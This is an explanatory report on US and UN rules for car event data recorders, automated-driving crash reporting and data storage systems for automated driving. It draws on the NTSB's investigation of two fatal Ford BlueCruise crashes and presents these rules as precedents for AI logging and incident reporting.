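# Car crash recorders and automated-driving crash reports as precedents for AI logging and incident reporting

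## The US event data recorder rule and what it leaves out

A crash recorder stores data about a vehicle's motion and controls so that investigators can reconstruct an accident. The best-known ones are in aircraft. Airliners must carry two, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound, in housings that can survive fire and deep water. After an accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) collects the recorders and reads them in its own laboratory. The board is an independent federal agency that neither operates airlines nor regulates them. It investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant events in other modes of transport, determines the probable cause and recommends changes (NTSB, 2026), but it cannot compel anyone to make them.

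Cars fall between aircraft and AI systems. An AI developer usually keeps whatever logs exist of its system's behavior on its own servers, and rules about those logs are recent. Nearly every new car has a recorder, though US law does not require one, and local police rather than federal investigators handle almost all crashes. When driver-assistance software was steering, much of the evidence about that software is stored in memory that only the manufacturer can decode. Investigators have been working around this problem for about a decade, longer than anyone has spent on the equivalent problem with AI agents.

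The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes vehicle standards, investigates defects and orders recalls. NHTSA and the NTSB both use a scale of automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level 1 system helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 system controls both at once, but the driver must keep supervising. Systems at Levels 3 to 5, called automated driving systems (ADS), perform the whole driving task. At Level 3 a human must take over when prompted, at Level 4 the system needs no human fallback within set conditions, and at Level 5 it has no such limits. Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system, even though the driver may let go of the wheel on some highways.

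### How Part 563 works

An event data recorder (EDR) is a function, usually inside the airbag control module, that saves a few seconds of vehicle data around a crash. Manufacturers began fitting EDRs voluntarily. In the late 1990s NHTSA received two petitions to make them compulsory and denied both, partly because the industry was already adopting them. A third petition, in 2001, asked NHTSA to require EDRs and standardize their data. NHTSA agreed only to standardize the data, which it did in *Event Data Recorders* (2006), the rule that created Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations. NHTSA estimated that 64 percent of new vehicles already had a recorder, and it did not want expensive requirements to lower that share.

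Part 563 is an "if equipped" rule. A manufacturer may sell a car without an EDR, but any EDR it installs must meet the standard. NHTSA proposed making EDRs mandatory in 2012, then withdrew the proposal in 2019 because almost every new car already had one. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), an amendment to the rule, put the share at 99.5 percent of light vehicles for model year 2021.

While the car is running, the recorder keeps overwriting a short buffer in temporary memory. A crash counts as an "event" when the car's speed changes by 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag or another single-use restraint fires. The recorder then copies the buffer into permanent memory, using power from a capacitor because the crash may have cut off the battery. The recorder must lock the file if an airbag fired; otherwise, a later event can overwrite it. Hitting a pedestrian may not slow a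 car enough to trigger a recording. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, suggested adding automatic emergency braking as a trigger, but NHTSA said this was outside the scope of its 2024 rule.

Every EDR must store 15 data elements, including the change in speed during the impact and whether the driver wore a seat belt. For the seconds before the impact, they include speed, accelerator or throttle position, and whether the brake was on. Another 30 elements, including steering input, are mostly required only if the recorder already stores them. None of the 45 elements shows whether driver-assistance software was in control.

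The data must survive the front and side crash tests that cars already undergo, and must stay readable for ten days afterwards. Aircraft recorders must meet a much stricter standard. NHTSA had first proposed that the data also survive a fuel-system crash test and stay readable for thirty days.

Part 563 also requires manufacturers to ensure that a tool for reading the EDR is commercially available. NHTSA originally wanted manufacturers to publish enough technical information for third parties to build one. Under either approach, a police department can buy the equipment and read a recorder without the carmaker's help, provided it has the owner's consent or a court order, as the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 generally requires.

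### From 5 seconds to 20

The 2006 rule set the pre-crash recording time at 5 seconds, with 2 samples a second. NHTSA had proposed 8 seconds but reduced it because it feared overloading the recorder's processor. In December 2015, Congress passed the FAST Act, a transportation law that required NHTSA to study how many seconds of pre-crash data investigators need and then set the recording time by regulation.

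Researchers at Virginia Tech did the study for NHTSA. They went through existing recorder files and found that 5 seconds of data missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes, 64 percent of intersection crashes and 88 percent of road departures. The files didn't show how much earlier the steering began, so the researchers also used naturalistic driving studies, in which instrumented cars record ordinary people's driving over long periods. Twenty seconds was enough to capture the driver's pre-crash actions in 90 percent of that data. Excluding intersections, 12.3 seconds was enough.

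SAE's recorder committee objected that the study measured what drivers did, not what caused the crash, and that its cars were too old to have modern safety systems. General Motors thought 8 seconds was enough. NHTSA replied that driver error contributes to most crashes, so investigators need to see the driver's actions. That seems right, though it applies better to a car with a human driver than to one that is steering itself. Several commenters, including the NTSB, wanted recorders to capture new kinds of data as well as a longer period. NHTSA agreed that extra data elements might help but declined to add any because Congress had asked only about duration.

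The December 2024 rule set the new standard at 20 seconds and 10 samples a second, with compliance due in September 2027. At 74.7 mph, the speed of the Ford in the San Antonio crash described below, the difference looks like this:

| | 2006 rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-crash recording | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Samples per second | 2 | 10 |
| Readings per data element | 11 | 201 |
| Road covered at 74.7 mph | about 167 m | about 668 m |
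| Distance between readings | about 17 m | about 3 m |

A driver can tap and release the brake within a 17-meter gap between recorded readings without the recorder's file showing it, but this is much harder when the gap is 3 meters.

SAE, Fiat Chrysler and the carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, then each petitioned for reconsideration. Their technical arguments were about memory and backup power. The recorder has to hold 20 seconds of data in temporary memory and then write it to permanent storage, possibly after the battery has lost power. Writing more data takes longer, so the recorder might need bigger capacitors for backup power. The suppliers' association added that bigger capacitors can change the circuit board, the housing and the space the unit needs in the car, and might require new crash tests.

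The size of this burden depends on what one counts. NHTSA calculated that the seven affected elements need about 1.33 kilobytes more per event, and priced a capacitor upgrade at two cents. General Motors said its memory per event would have to grow from about 720 bytes to 8,260, but it assumed recording all 46 of its pre-crash elements at the new rate, and the rule covers seven at most. NHTSA estimated a total cost of $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, while the Alliance estimated $5.40 per vehicle plus $8.4 million in development and testing for each manufacturer.

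The carmakers also made a stronger argument, that they might switch off any EDR they could not redesign in time, which an "if equipped" rule allows. In 2024 NHTSA wrote that it did not share this concern and saw no compelling reason for a phase-in. In its final rule of May 2026, *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the agency accepted both arguments and called the earlier timetable a likely "regulatory failure." Under the revised timetable, the new standard applies to 25 percent of each manufacturer's EDR-equipped vehicles from September 2028, 50 percent from September 2029, 75 percent from September 2030 and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until 2032.

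Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay. It argued that over 99 percent of vehicles already have EDRs, that the change needs little memory and minimal new software, and that full compliance would now come more than a decade after the deadline Congress had set. NHTSA had itself made the point about software when it proposed the change in 2022. A vehicle-technology group at IEEE, the engineers' professional body, called the delay a "failure of regulatory duty" and also said the change needed little memory. The group had its own interest, since it wanted NHTSA to adopt IEEE's recording standard, 1616.1.

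NHTSA estimates that the delay will save $35.54 million to $89.82 million between 2027 and 2030. These figures are the 2024 rule's estimated yearly cost, in updated dollars, multiplied by the share of vehicles excused each year, which adds up to two and a half years' worth. NHTSA did not separately estimate the cost of redesigning a model halfway through its production life, which was the carmakers' main complaint, or the safety benefit of the data lost to the delay. The carmakers probably had a fair point about models late in development, but the threat to disable recorders worked only because NHTSA had never made them compulsory.

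### San Antonio, recorder by recorder

Twenty seconds of speed and braking data would still not show whether a person or an automated system was driving. On the night of February 24, 2024, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which also covers a crash in Philadelphia, describes what each of the Ford's recording systems held.

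San Antonio police removed the airbag control module, which contained the EDR, and retrieved the data. The file covered the last 5 seconds before impact and sampled speed five times a second, more often than the rule requires. It showed an impact speed of 74.7 mph, with no braking, no pressure on the accelerator and no evasive steering. It also showed that automatic emergency braking was on but had not been triggered. Part 563 does not require data on automatic emergency braking, but Ford had included it, which let investigators rule out the possibility that the driver had turned the system off. The file contained no data on BlueCruise.

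The driver-monitoring module processes images from a driver-facing camera. It saves data only when BlueCruise is engaged, so a saved file is evidence that the automation was on. In the last 5 seconds, the driver looked at the center screen, where navigation directions would have appeared, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. Between those glances he looked at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The software still classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, because it issued an alert only after 5 unbroken seconds of looking away, and a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count.

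The BlueCruise module should have been the most useful, because it was designed to save what the camera and radar had detected ahead, the system's confidence level, whether it had issued a collision warning, and six images of the road. It saved nothing from the crash, so nobody knows whether the Ford's sensors detected the Honda. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, so the car did have power. The NTSB never established why the module saved nothing.

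Ford also had telematics data, which a vehicle sends wirelessly to its manufacturer, from two programs that the NTSB calls Telematic One and Telematic Two. Telematic One logged speed and BlueCruise status once a second on approved highways, but its data stopped about 5 minutes and 30 seconds before the crash. Telematic Two, which Ford ran on a limited random sample of cars, sent a short record whenever the driver-monitoring status changed. It recorded two alerts telling the driver to look at the road, at 29 and 8 seconds before impact, and its last entry came at 6 seconds. Neither program transmitted data on airbag deployment, and Ford learned of the crash from an online forum.

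Investigators combined Telematic Two with the driver-monitoring file and worked out that the driver had looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. According to Ford's notes of a conversation with him, he said he was "definitely paying attention to the road" and did not recall any alerts. Without the two voluntary recordings, investigators would have had little evidence to check his account against.

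The police could read the airbag module because Part 563 requires automakers to make a tool for reading it commercially available. That requirement does not cover the other modules. Ford had to retrieve and decrypt their contents, and it needed a special tool from the supplier for the driver-monitoring data. The driver had told police at the scene that BlueCruise was on, but the NTSB said that neither it nor the police could have determined this from the car without Ford's support. Ford cooperated, but Part 563 did not require it to record the data.

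The Philadelphia crash, eight days later, involved the same model and killed two people. This time the BlueCruise module worked and recorded the kind of evidence missing from San Antonio. The combined camera and radar data first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, while emergency braking required 5. But the module kept only 2 seconds of pre-crash data, too little to tell whether a car ahead had blocked the view until it swerved away. The driver-monitoring file recorded the driver as looking at the road for the full 5 seconds, but the module's one photograph showed her holding a dark object at the top of the steering wheel. When investigators put a test driver in the same position with a phone, the system recorded him as looking at the windshield while he was looking at the phone. The error in the crash log would have been hard to detect without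 the photograph.

### The NTSB's requests

The NTSB had been asking for this kind of data since 2017, after it investigated a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, that involved partial automation. It asked the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent, to define the data needed to understand automated control systems in a crash (Recommendation H-17-37). It asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles and to make sure its own staff and NTSB investigators could readily get the data (H-17-39). It also asked for a standard reporting format and for manufacturers to report crashes and miles driven with automation on (H-17-40). In 2020 the NTSB rated the responses to all three recommendations unacceptable. NHTSA's 2021 crash-reporting order later met H-17-40 in part.

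NHTSA came closest to acting in fall 2024, when its regulatory agenda listed an early-stage proposal to add automation data to Part 563. It dropped the plan in 2025. The NTSB called the inaction "alarming," given that the European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their automation systems.

In March 2026 the board closed the three old recommendations as failures and replaced the recording request with H-26-3. The board now asks NHTSA to amend Part 563 so that every new car capable of Level 2 driving records, at a minimum, whether the system was available, whether it was engaged or had refused to engage, what alerts it gave the driver, and any faults. The new request is more concrete than the 2017 version, and it would end the "if equipped" option for these cars. It does not repeat the demand that investigators have ready access, but that may not be necessary, because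 the existing duty to sell a reading tool would presumably cover any data that Part 563 requires an EDR to hold. A police department could then check for itself whether the software was driving.

The NTSB sent the recommendation to NHTSA on April 14, 2026, and asked for an answer within 90 days. On May 18 NHTSA published its new version of Part 563, which moved the compliance dates and added no data elements.

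## The US order to report automated-driving crashes

The data in a car's recorders are of little use if nobody who could read them knows about the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month. NHTSA's main tool for finding such crashes is the Standing General Order, which it issued in June 2021 and has amended three times. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system or an ADS was in use.

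NHTSA used an order instead of a regulation to require automated-driving crash reports. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) rests on 49 U.S.C. 30166(g), which lets the agency order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions." An order does not need the public comment process that Part 563 went through, so companies had to start reporting ten days after NHTSA served them. But the order binds only the companies on an attached list, not drivers, and it expires. The first version went to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. The list now has 106, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of parts and software.

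### What a company must report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It covers a crash on a public road if the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, so a crash still counts if the driver took the wheel just before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement. The order also covers crashes in which the automated vehicle hits nothing, such as when it brakes suddenly and allegedly causes a collision behind it.

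The deadline runs from when a company receives "notice," which means information from any source that a crash happened or is alleged to have happened. The source can be a news story, a lawsuit, a customer's complaint or a signal from the car, and the deadline applies even if the company has not verified the facts. But the order does not require companies to look for crashes.

The company must report a crash within five calendar days of receiving notice of it if someone died or went to a hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, or any vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. Vulnerable road users include pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and anyone else who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. If the automated vehicle has an ADS, the company must also report a crash that results in a tow-away within five days.

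Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly, with each report due on the 15th of the following month. A crash qualifies if the company reasonably expects the property damage to exceed $1,000. A crash with less expected damage qualifies only if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. The order does not require monthly reports for Level 2 cars.

A company must update a five-day report if it receives materially new information about any of nine fields, such as the severity of injuries or whether the automation was engaged. The update is due on the 15th of the month after the information arrives. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations.

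NHTSA publishes the reports after removing personal information. Companies can claim only three fields as confidential business information: the name of the automation version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain (the conditions its system was designed for), and the narrative. The company must submit a letter supporting its claim, and NHTSA withholds the material until its chief counsel rules on the claim. These fields contain much of what an outsider would need to understand why a crash happened, and Tesla has used the exemption heavily.

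### What changed after 2021

The original order was stricter in most respects. Companies had one day to report a serious crash and had to file an update on the tenth day, even if they had learned nothing new. They also had to file a report every month, even if only to confirm that they had nothing to report. A crash involving a Level 2 system counted as serious if a vehicle was towed away, and any ADS crash with any property damage had to be included in a monthly report. Companies also had to file a one-day report if a cyclist allegedly caused a crash without being hit, whereas the current order requires that the cyclist be hit.

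The first amendment, in August 2021, changed only the filing portal. The second amendment, in force by the time of the two Ford crashes, set a five-day deadline for Level 2 crashes involving only a tow-away or an airbag deployment and kept the one-day deadline for the others. The third amendment removed the one-day deadline, the automatic updates and the empty monthly reports.

Four examples show the effect:

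| Crash | 2021 order | Current order |
|---|---|---|
| A Level 2 car strikes a cyclist | Report within 1 day, update on day 10 | Report within 5 days |
| A tow truck removes a Level 2 car after a crash with no injury, airbag deployment or vulnerable road user struck | Report within 1 day, update on day 10 | No report |
| A robotaxi hits a bollard and does $300 of damage | Monthly report | Monthly report |
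| Another car hits a stationary robotaxi and does $900 of damage, with no injury | Monthly report | No report |

The bollard crash is reportable even though the damage was small, because the robotaxi struck an object. In the last example, the robotaxi struck nothing and another vehicle was involved, so the $1,000 threshold applies. The company would have to file a monthly report if the damage were $1,100, and a five-day report if either vehicle needed a tow.

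The NTSB's 2026 report on the Ford crashes still lists a tow-away among the criteria for reporting Level 2 crashes, but the current order applies that criterion only to vehicles with an ADS.

Consumer Reports' statement *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version no longer required some reports and did little about underreporting. NHTSA argues that minor crashes rarely give it anything to act on. That argument is reasonable for a scratched bumper on a stationary robotaxi, but weaker for a Level 2 crash in which a car had to be towed.

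### Why Tesla files most of the reports

Many crashes probably go unreported. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash only from the online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash only because NTSB investigators contacted it. It then reported both crashes to NHTSA, so it appears to have met its deadline, which started only when it had notice.

Ford told the NTSB that it looks for crashes through its insurance service program, NHTSA's complaints database, telematics, news coverage and social media. Over 90 percent of the incidents it reviews come from the insurance program, and in most of them BlueCruise was off. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports. Drivers or their representatives were the source for 16. Ford credited telematics for two, but one involved a test of a developmental system, and the driver reported the other crash, according to its description.

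Tesla filed 2,439 Level 2 reports in the same period, about 85 percent of the total. The next two carmakers filed 99 and 60, and nine others filed fewer than ten each. Tesla gave telematics as the source for 83 percent of its reports. Without airbag data, Ford's telematics programs could not reliably identify a reportable crash.

The number of reports a company files depends on how many miles its cars drive with automation on, how often they crash per mile, and what share of those crashes the company finds out about. Suppose two companies' cars each have 1,000 reportable crashes. If one company detects 90 percent and the other 5 percent, they will file 900 and 50 reports. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the public page for the data, warns against comparing companies for this reason. The order does not require companies to report their fleet size or mileage, so readers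 cannot adjust the counts for either.

Telematics may not explain the whole gap. Without its telematics reports, Tesla would still have about 415 reports, more than four times as many as the next carmaker. Tesla's drivers may use the automation more, or its cars may crash more often when it is in use, but the reports can't show which.

Tesla doesn't learn of every crash either. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, in April 2024, it wrote that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or another explosive restraint had fired. Airbags deployed in only about 18 percent of crashes reported to US police in 2021. A damaged antenna or poor cellular coverage could also prevent Tesla from receiving the data.

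The order therefore gives companies a reason not to invest in detecting crashes. A company that does gets more reporting deadlines and a higher crash total that makes it look worse, while one that hears about crashes only from its customers can comply fully and report almost nothing. To address this, the NTSB asked NHTSA in Recommendation H-26-2 to require new Level 2-capable cars to have telematics that notify the manufacturer of any crash reportable under the order. Much of the equipment already exists. After the Philadelphia crash, the Ford's emergency-call feature called 911, but the crash data it sent to Ford did not include whether BlueCruise was on.

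This recommendation would improve the data more than a shorter deadline would. Comparing companies would still require someone to collect the mileage.

### The changes NHTSA refused

In spring 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on renewing the order's data collection. Several commenters wanted NHTSA to collect more data. NHTSA replied in a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), and made no changes to the order.

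On mileage, NHTSA wrote that the order is an early-warning system, not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. It can ask for a company's mileage during an investigation if needed. It objected that reporting near misses, which involve no physical impact, would increase the burden on companies. It also rejected independent verification of the reports because checking would delay them, and the order exists to get allegations quickly, "while the evidence is still fresh." NHTSA added that it compares the reports with police records, media coverage and consumer complaints, and can open its own investigation.

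NHTSA estimates that companies now spend a combined 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319 under the previous version. It estimates the labor cost at about $2.4 million, or roughly $22,000 per company. Burden is therefore a weak reason for leaving mileage out of the reports, at least for robotaxi operators, who presumably know how far their own vehicles drive. A carmaker without good telematics might not know how far its customers drive with Level 2 engaged. The objection to reporting near misses is stronger, because someone would have to define a near miss and then search an enormous quantity of ordinary driving for them.

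The estimate assumes 3,704 initial Level 2 reports a year, which NHTSA says is consistent with the number it has received under the revised criteria. The NTSB's figures imply only about 2,870 Level 2 incidents in the four and a half years to December 2025. Either reporting has risen sharply or the two agencies are counting different things.

### Cruise's missing sentence

The best-known enforcement case concerns a crash that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, did report. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

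Cruise filed its one-day report on time and later filed the ten-day update. Neither report mentioned the dragging, although Cruise employees had seen it on video before the company filed the first one. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 and said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the department the full video.

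In a September 2024 consent order, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, submit a plan for complying with the Standing General Order, and give NHTSA regular information about its operations, including fleet size and mileage. In a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department that November, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

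These sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and the NHTSA penalty was about 1 percent of the current maximum. Losing the California permits hurt Cruise much more, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. The case shows that the duty to report truthfully can be enforced under criminal law. It also somewhat supports the commenters who wanted verification, because the omission was in the narrative, which the company writes itself, and an official reading only the two reports would have had no reason to suspect it.

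The third amendment removed the ten-day update that had given Cruise a second chance to correct its account. A company must now file an update only when it receives new information, though it should tell NHTSA if it discovers an error. The update rule may not help much if staff knew the missing fact from the start, because that fact would not be new information.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla was reporting crashes on time. It had found numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes, most of them subject to one-day or five-day deadlines. Tesla had submitted many of them in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It told NHTSA that a problem in its data collection had caused the delays and that it had since fixed the problem.

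NHTSA opened the inquiry, an "audit query," to find out the cause and extent of the delays. It also planned to check whether Tesla still had crashes to report and whether the late reports contained all the required data. The reporting deadline runs from when a company has notice of a crash, so a long gap between a crash and its report does not by itself prove a violation. Tesla learns of most of its reported crashes through telematics, so NHTSA would need information from Tesla's own systems about when the data reached the company and what happened to them afterwards.

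### Investigations and recalls

Despite these gaps, the reports have been useful. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after identifying four reports under the order. Each described a crash that happened in poor visibility, such as sun glare or fog, while the Level 2 system that Tesla calls Full Self-Driving was engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. Four reports are far too few to calculate a crash rate, but they were enough for NHTSA to suspect a specific defect, which supports its view of the order as an early warning.

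NHTSA also used the reports, among other sources, in its Autopilot investigation. During that investigation, in December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars to add stronger controls to keep drivers attentive.

Minor crashes can also reveal safety problems. In May 2024 NHTSA began investigating the robotaxi company Waymo over 22 incidents, some of which Waymo had reported under the order. The 22 included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. A year later Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 robotaxis because they risked hitting gates, chains and similar barriers. A rule that required reports only for injuries or expensive damage would have missed much of this pattern. The current order still requires companies to report such crashes because the robotaxi is the one that hits the object.

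### Renewal and the permanent rule

The third amendment runs for three years from April 24, 2025, but NHTSA also needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect the reports. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to respond to a federal data collection that lacks a valid OMB control number. OMB last approved the crash-report collection in March 2023, for three years.

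In early March 2026 NHTSA announced that it would seek an "extension" of a current approval. By late May it was asking for the "reinstatement" of a previous one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed. If so, a company that missed a deadline during the gap might have a defense against penalties. NHTSA kept publishing reports, and its public page came to include those through May 15, 2026. Comments on the reinstatement request were due in late June.

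NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a regulation (RIN 2127-AM63). As of its May notice, the agency had not published a proposal, but it said it would reconsider the 30-second window in that rulemaking. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was also developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. Without a permanent rule or another extension, the duty to report will end in April 2028.

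## UN data storage rules for automated driving, and how AI law compares

Since 2021, some cars outside the United States have had to record whether automation was driving, a record the NTSB has wanted since 2017. The rule comes from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body in Geneva where governments negotiate common vehicle standards.

In the United States, a carmaker certifies its own vehicles, and NHTSA checks some of them afterwards. Most other large markets use type approval, in which an authority must approve a model before the carmaker can sell it. Under a 1958 agreement, a country chooses which UN regulations to apply and accepts approvals that other countries grant under them. Germany, for example, approved Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system in 2021 under UN Regulation 157. EU law includes UN regulations either as requirements or as alternatives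 to its own rules (European Commission, 2025).

The United States and China belong instead to a 1998 agreement, which produces "global technical regulations" and involves no approvals. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), when WP.29 votes for a regulation, each member is expected to start writing some or all of it into national law, but a member that decides it can't do so only has to explain why in writing.

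### Two recorders with different jobs

The UN rules treat the EDR and the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) as separate devices. An EDR stores physical data about a crash, while a DSSAD logs when the automated system was driving and what requests it made to the human. In *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, Chen and Hynd (2025) advised the British government that a DSSAD should record the collisions with pedestrians and cyclists that an EDR can miss, as well as events without any impact, such as the system stopping the car because it can't continue driving.

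UN Regulation 160 covers EDRs in cars and vans, and Regulation 169 covers those in heavy vehicles. The EU's General Safety Regulation of 2019 makes EDRs compulsory, whereas in the United States they are optional. The EU requirement has applied to new models of car and van since July 2022 and to all new cars and vans since July 2024. For trucks and buses, it has applied to new models since January 2026 and will apply to all new vehicles from January 2029.

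The EU was stricter than the United States about privacy too. Its regulation bars EDRs from storing the last four digits of the vehicle identification number, or anything else that could identify the vehicle or its owner. National authorities may obtain the data only for accident research and analysis. Regulation 160, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, also excludes location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the crash from the recorded data. These omissions make a file much harder to trace once someone has copied it into a research database, though they matter less when police have removed the recorder from a particular wreck, since the police know whose car it was.

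Regulation 160 shares a gap with Part 563. If a car has no sensor designed to supply a data element, the carmaker need not add one. The UN is still completing its list of data elements for Level 2 systems. In May 2026 Britain suggested a new EDR element showing the status of such a system, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes and summarizes WP.29's papers. The next set of EDR amendments is due in March 2027.

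### The log that Regulation 157 requires

Regulation 157 governs automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways. It took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, enough for traffic jams. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes. Any car with such a system must have a DSSAD, and the system may not switch on unless the DSSAD is working. If a similar rule had applied to BlueCruise, the Ford in San Antonio could not have entered hands-free mode with a recorder known to be faulty. The data would still have been lost if the fault had appeared only during the crash.

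The original text lists eleven events that the DSSAD must log:

- activation of the system
- deactivation, with the reason: the driver pressed the off switch, overrode the steering, or used the accelerator or brake while holding the wheel
- a transition demand, which is a request that the driver take over, with the reason: a planned event such as a motorway exit, an unplanned one such as bad weather, an unavailable driver, an absent or unbuckled driver, a system failure, or the driver's use of the brake or accelerator
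- reduction or suppression of the driver's input
- the start of an emergency maneuver
- the end of an emergency maneuver
- the signal that triggers the EDR
- a detected collision
- the start of a minimum risk maneuver, in which the system brings the car to a stop because nobody has taken over
- a severe failure of the lane keeping system
- a severe failure of the vehicle

Each entry records the event, the reason for it where one applies, the date, and the time to the second, accurate to ±1 second. An investigator must also be able to tell which software version was running. Several events may share a timestamp as long as their order is clear.

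The regulation sets no minimum storage capacity. The carmaker must document how much the DSSAD holds, and when the memory is full, the newest entry replaces the oldest. A footnote mentions one country's estimate that 2,500 timestamps would cover six months of use, or about 14 a day. The data must have "adequate protection against manipulation" such as erasure, but the regulation specifies no method.

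The regulation requires the data to survive the UN's front and side crash tests and remain retrievable if the car has lost power. Anyone with the right equipment must be able to read the data in a standardized way through at least the diagnostic port (the socket that garages use), and the carmaker must provide instructions. The regulation doesn't specify who is allowed to plug in, which is left to national law.

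### A takeover request that the driver ignores

Suppose that a car is driving itself along a motorway when heavy rain starts. The system asks the driver to take over, the driver does nothing, and the car is slowing to a stop when it is involved in a collision. The DSSAD might hold these entries:

| Time | Entry | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 17:02:11 | System activated | The system was driving from this moment |
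| 17:20:40 | Transition demand, unplanned event | When the system asked for help, and the type of reason |
| 17:20:52 | Minimum risk maneuver started | The driver had not taken over, so the system began to stop the car |
| 17:20:58 | Collision detected | The system was still driving at impact, since no deactivation comes before this entry |
| 17:20:58 | EDR triggered | Which moment in the log the EDR's undated file belongs to |

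Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond before the minimum risk maneuver starts. The log shows 12 seconds. Each timestamp may be off by a second, so the true gap was between 10 and 14 seconds and the system complied. If the log had shown 11 seconds, the gap could have been as short as 9, and the log alone would not prove compliance. (Errors from a single clock would probably cancel out, but the regulation doesn't promise that.)

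A different log entry could change the case. If the log showed a steering override at 17:20:50, the driver would have been in control for the last 8 seconds, and investigators would want to know whether they had enough time to understand the situation. If it showed that the system had suppressed the driver's input, investigators would ask why the driver's attempt to take over was blocked.

Chen and Hynd explain that in Great Britain, a record that the system was in control would make the company behind it legally liable instead of the person in the driver's seat. Other countries divide the blame differently, and a driver who ignores a request to take over may well be partly to blame. In either case, the log shows a court the order of events, but it can't show whether the warning was loud enough to notice or whether the sensors had detected the other vehicle.

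### The wider log in Regulation 185

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. In June 2025, WP.29 endorsed guidance for a DSSAD that would suit any automated driving system, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). The guidance keeps the timestamped events, which show who was driving. After a trigger such as a collision, the DSSAD also saves time-series data, meaning repeated measurements of the car's motion and of what its sensors picked up, which helps to show how well the car was driven.

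The working groups then moved the guidance into an annex of a new regulation on automated driving systems. WP.29 adopted it on June 24, 2026, together with a matching global technical regulation for the 1998 agreement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) called them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Both cover cars, vans, trucks, buses and small four-wheeled vehicles. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe) and on monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests.

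After the vote, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft regulation, numbered 185, to the countries in the 1958 agreement in a notice dated July 30. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will then count as adopted and take effect, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A country can accept the regulation but decline to apply it.

The annex requires timestamped entries for events such as activation, deactivation, leaving the conditions the system was designed for, and falling back to a safe stop. The DSSAD must also save images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after it. The working group left the images field blank in its first draft and settled on "mandatory" only in spring 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It had agreed in February how to define the "detected objects" in the data. Investigators in San Antonio lacked such a record, but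 Regulation 185 would not have required one because it does not cover Level 2 systems like BlueCruise.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes draft guidance on the regulation, under which cars with manual controls should also show activation and deactivation data on their own display, with privacy limits on who sees the timestamps. A police officer at the roadside might then be able to tell from the dashboard, at least in part, whether the system was driving. The rest of the data may be stored on or off the vehicle, as long as it can be retrieved through an interface that follows a public standard. Off-vehicle storage protects data from fire and impact, but it probably also means that the manufacturer holds the evidence. WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027.

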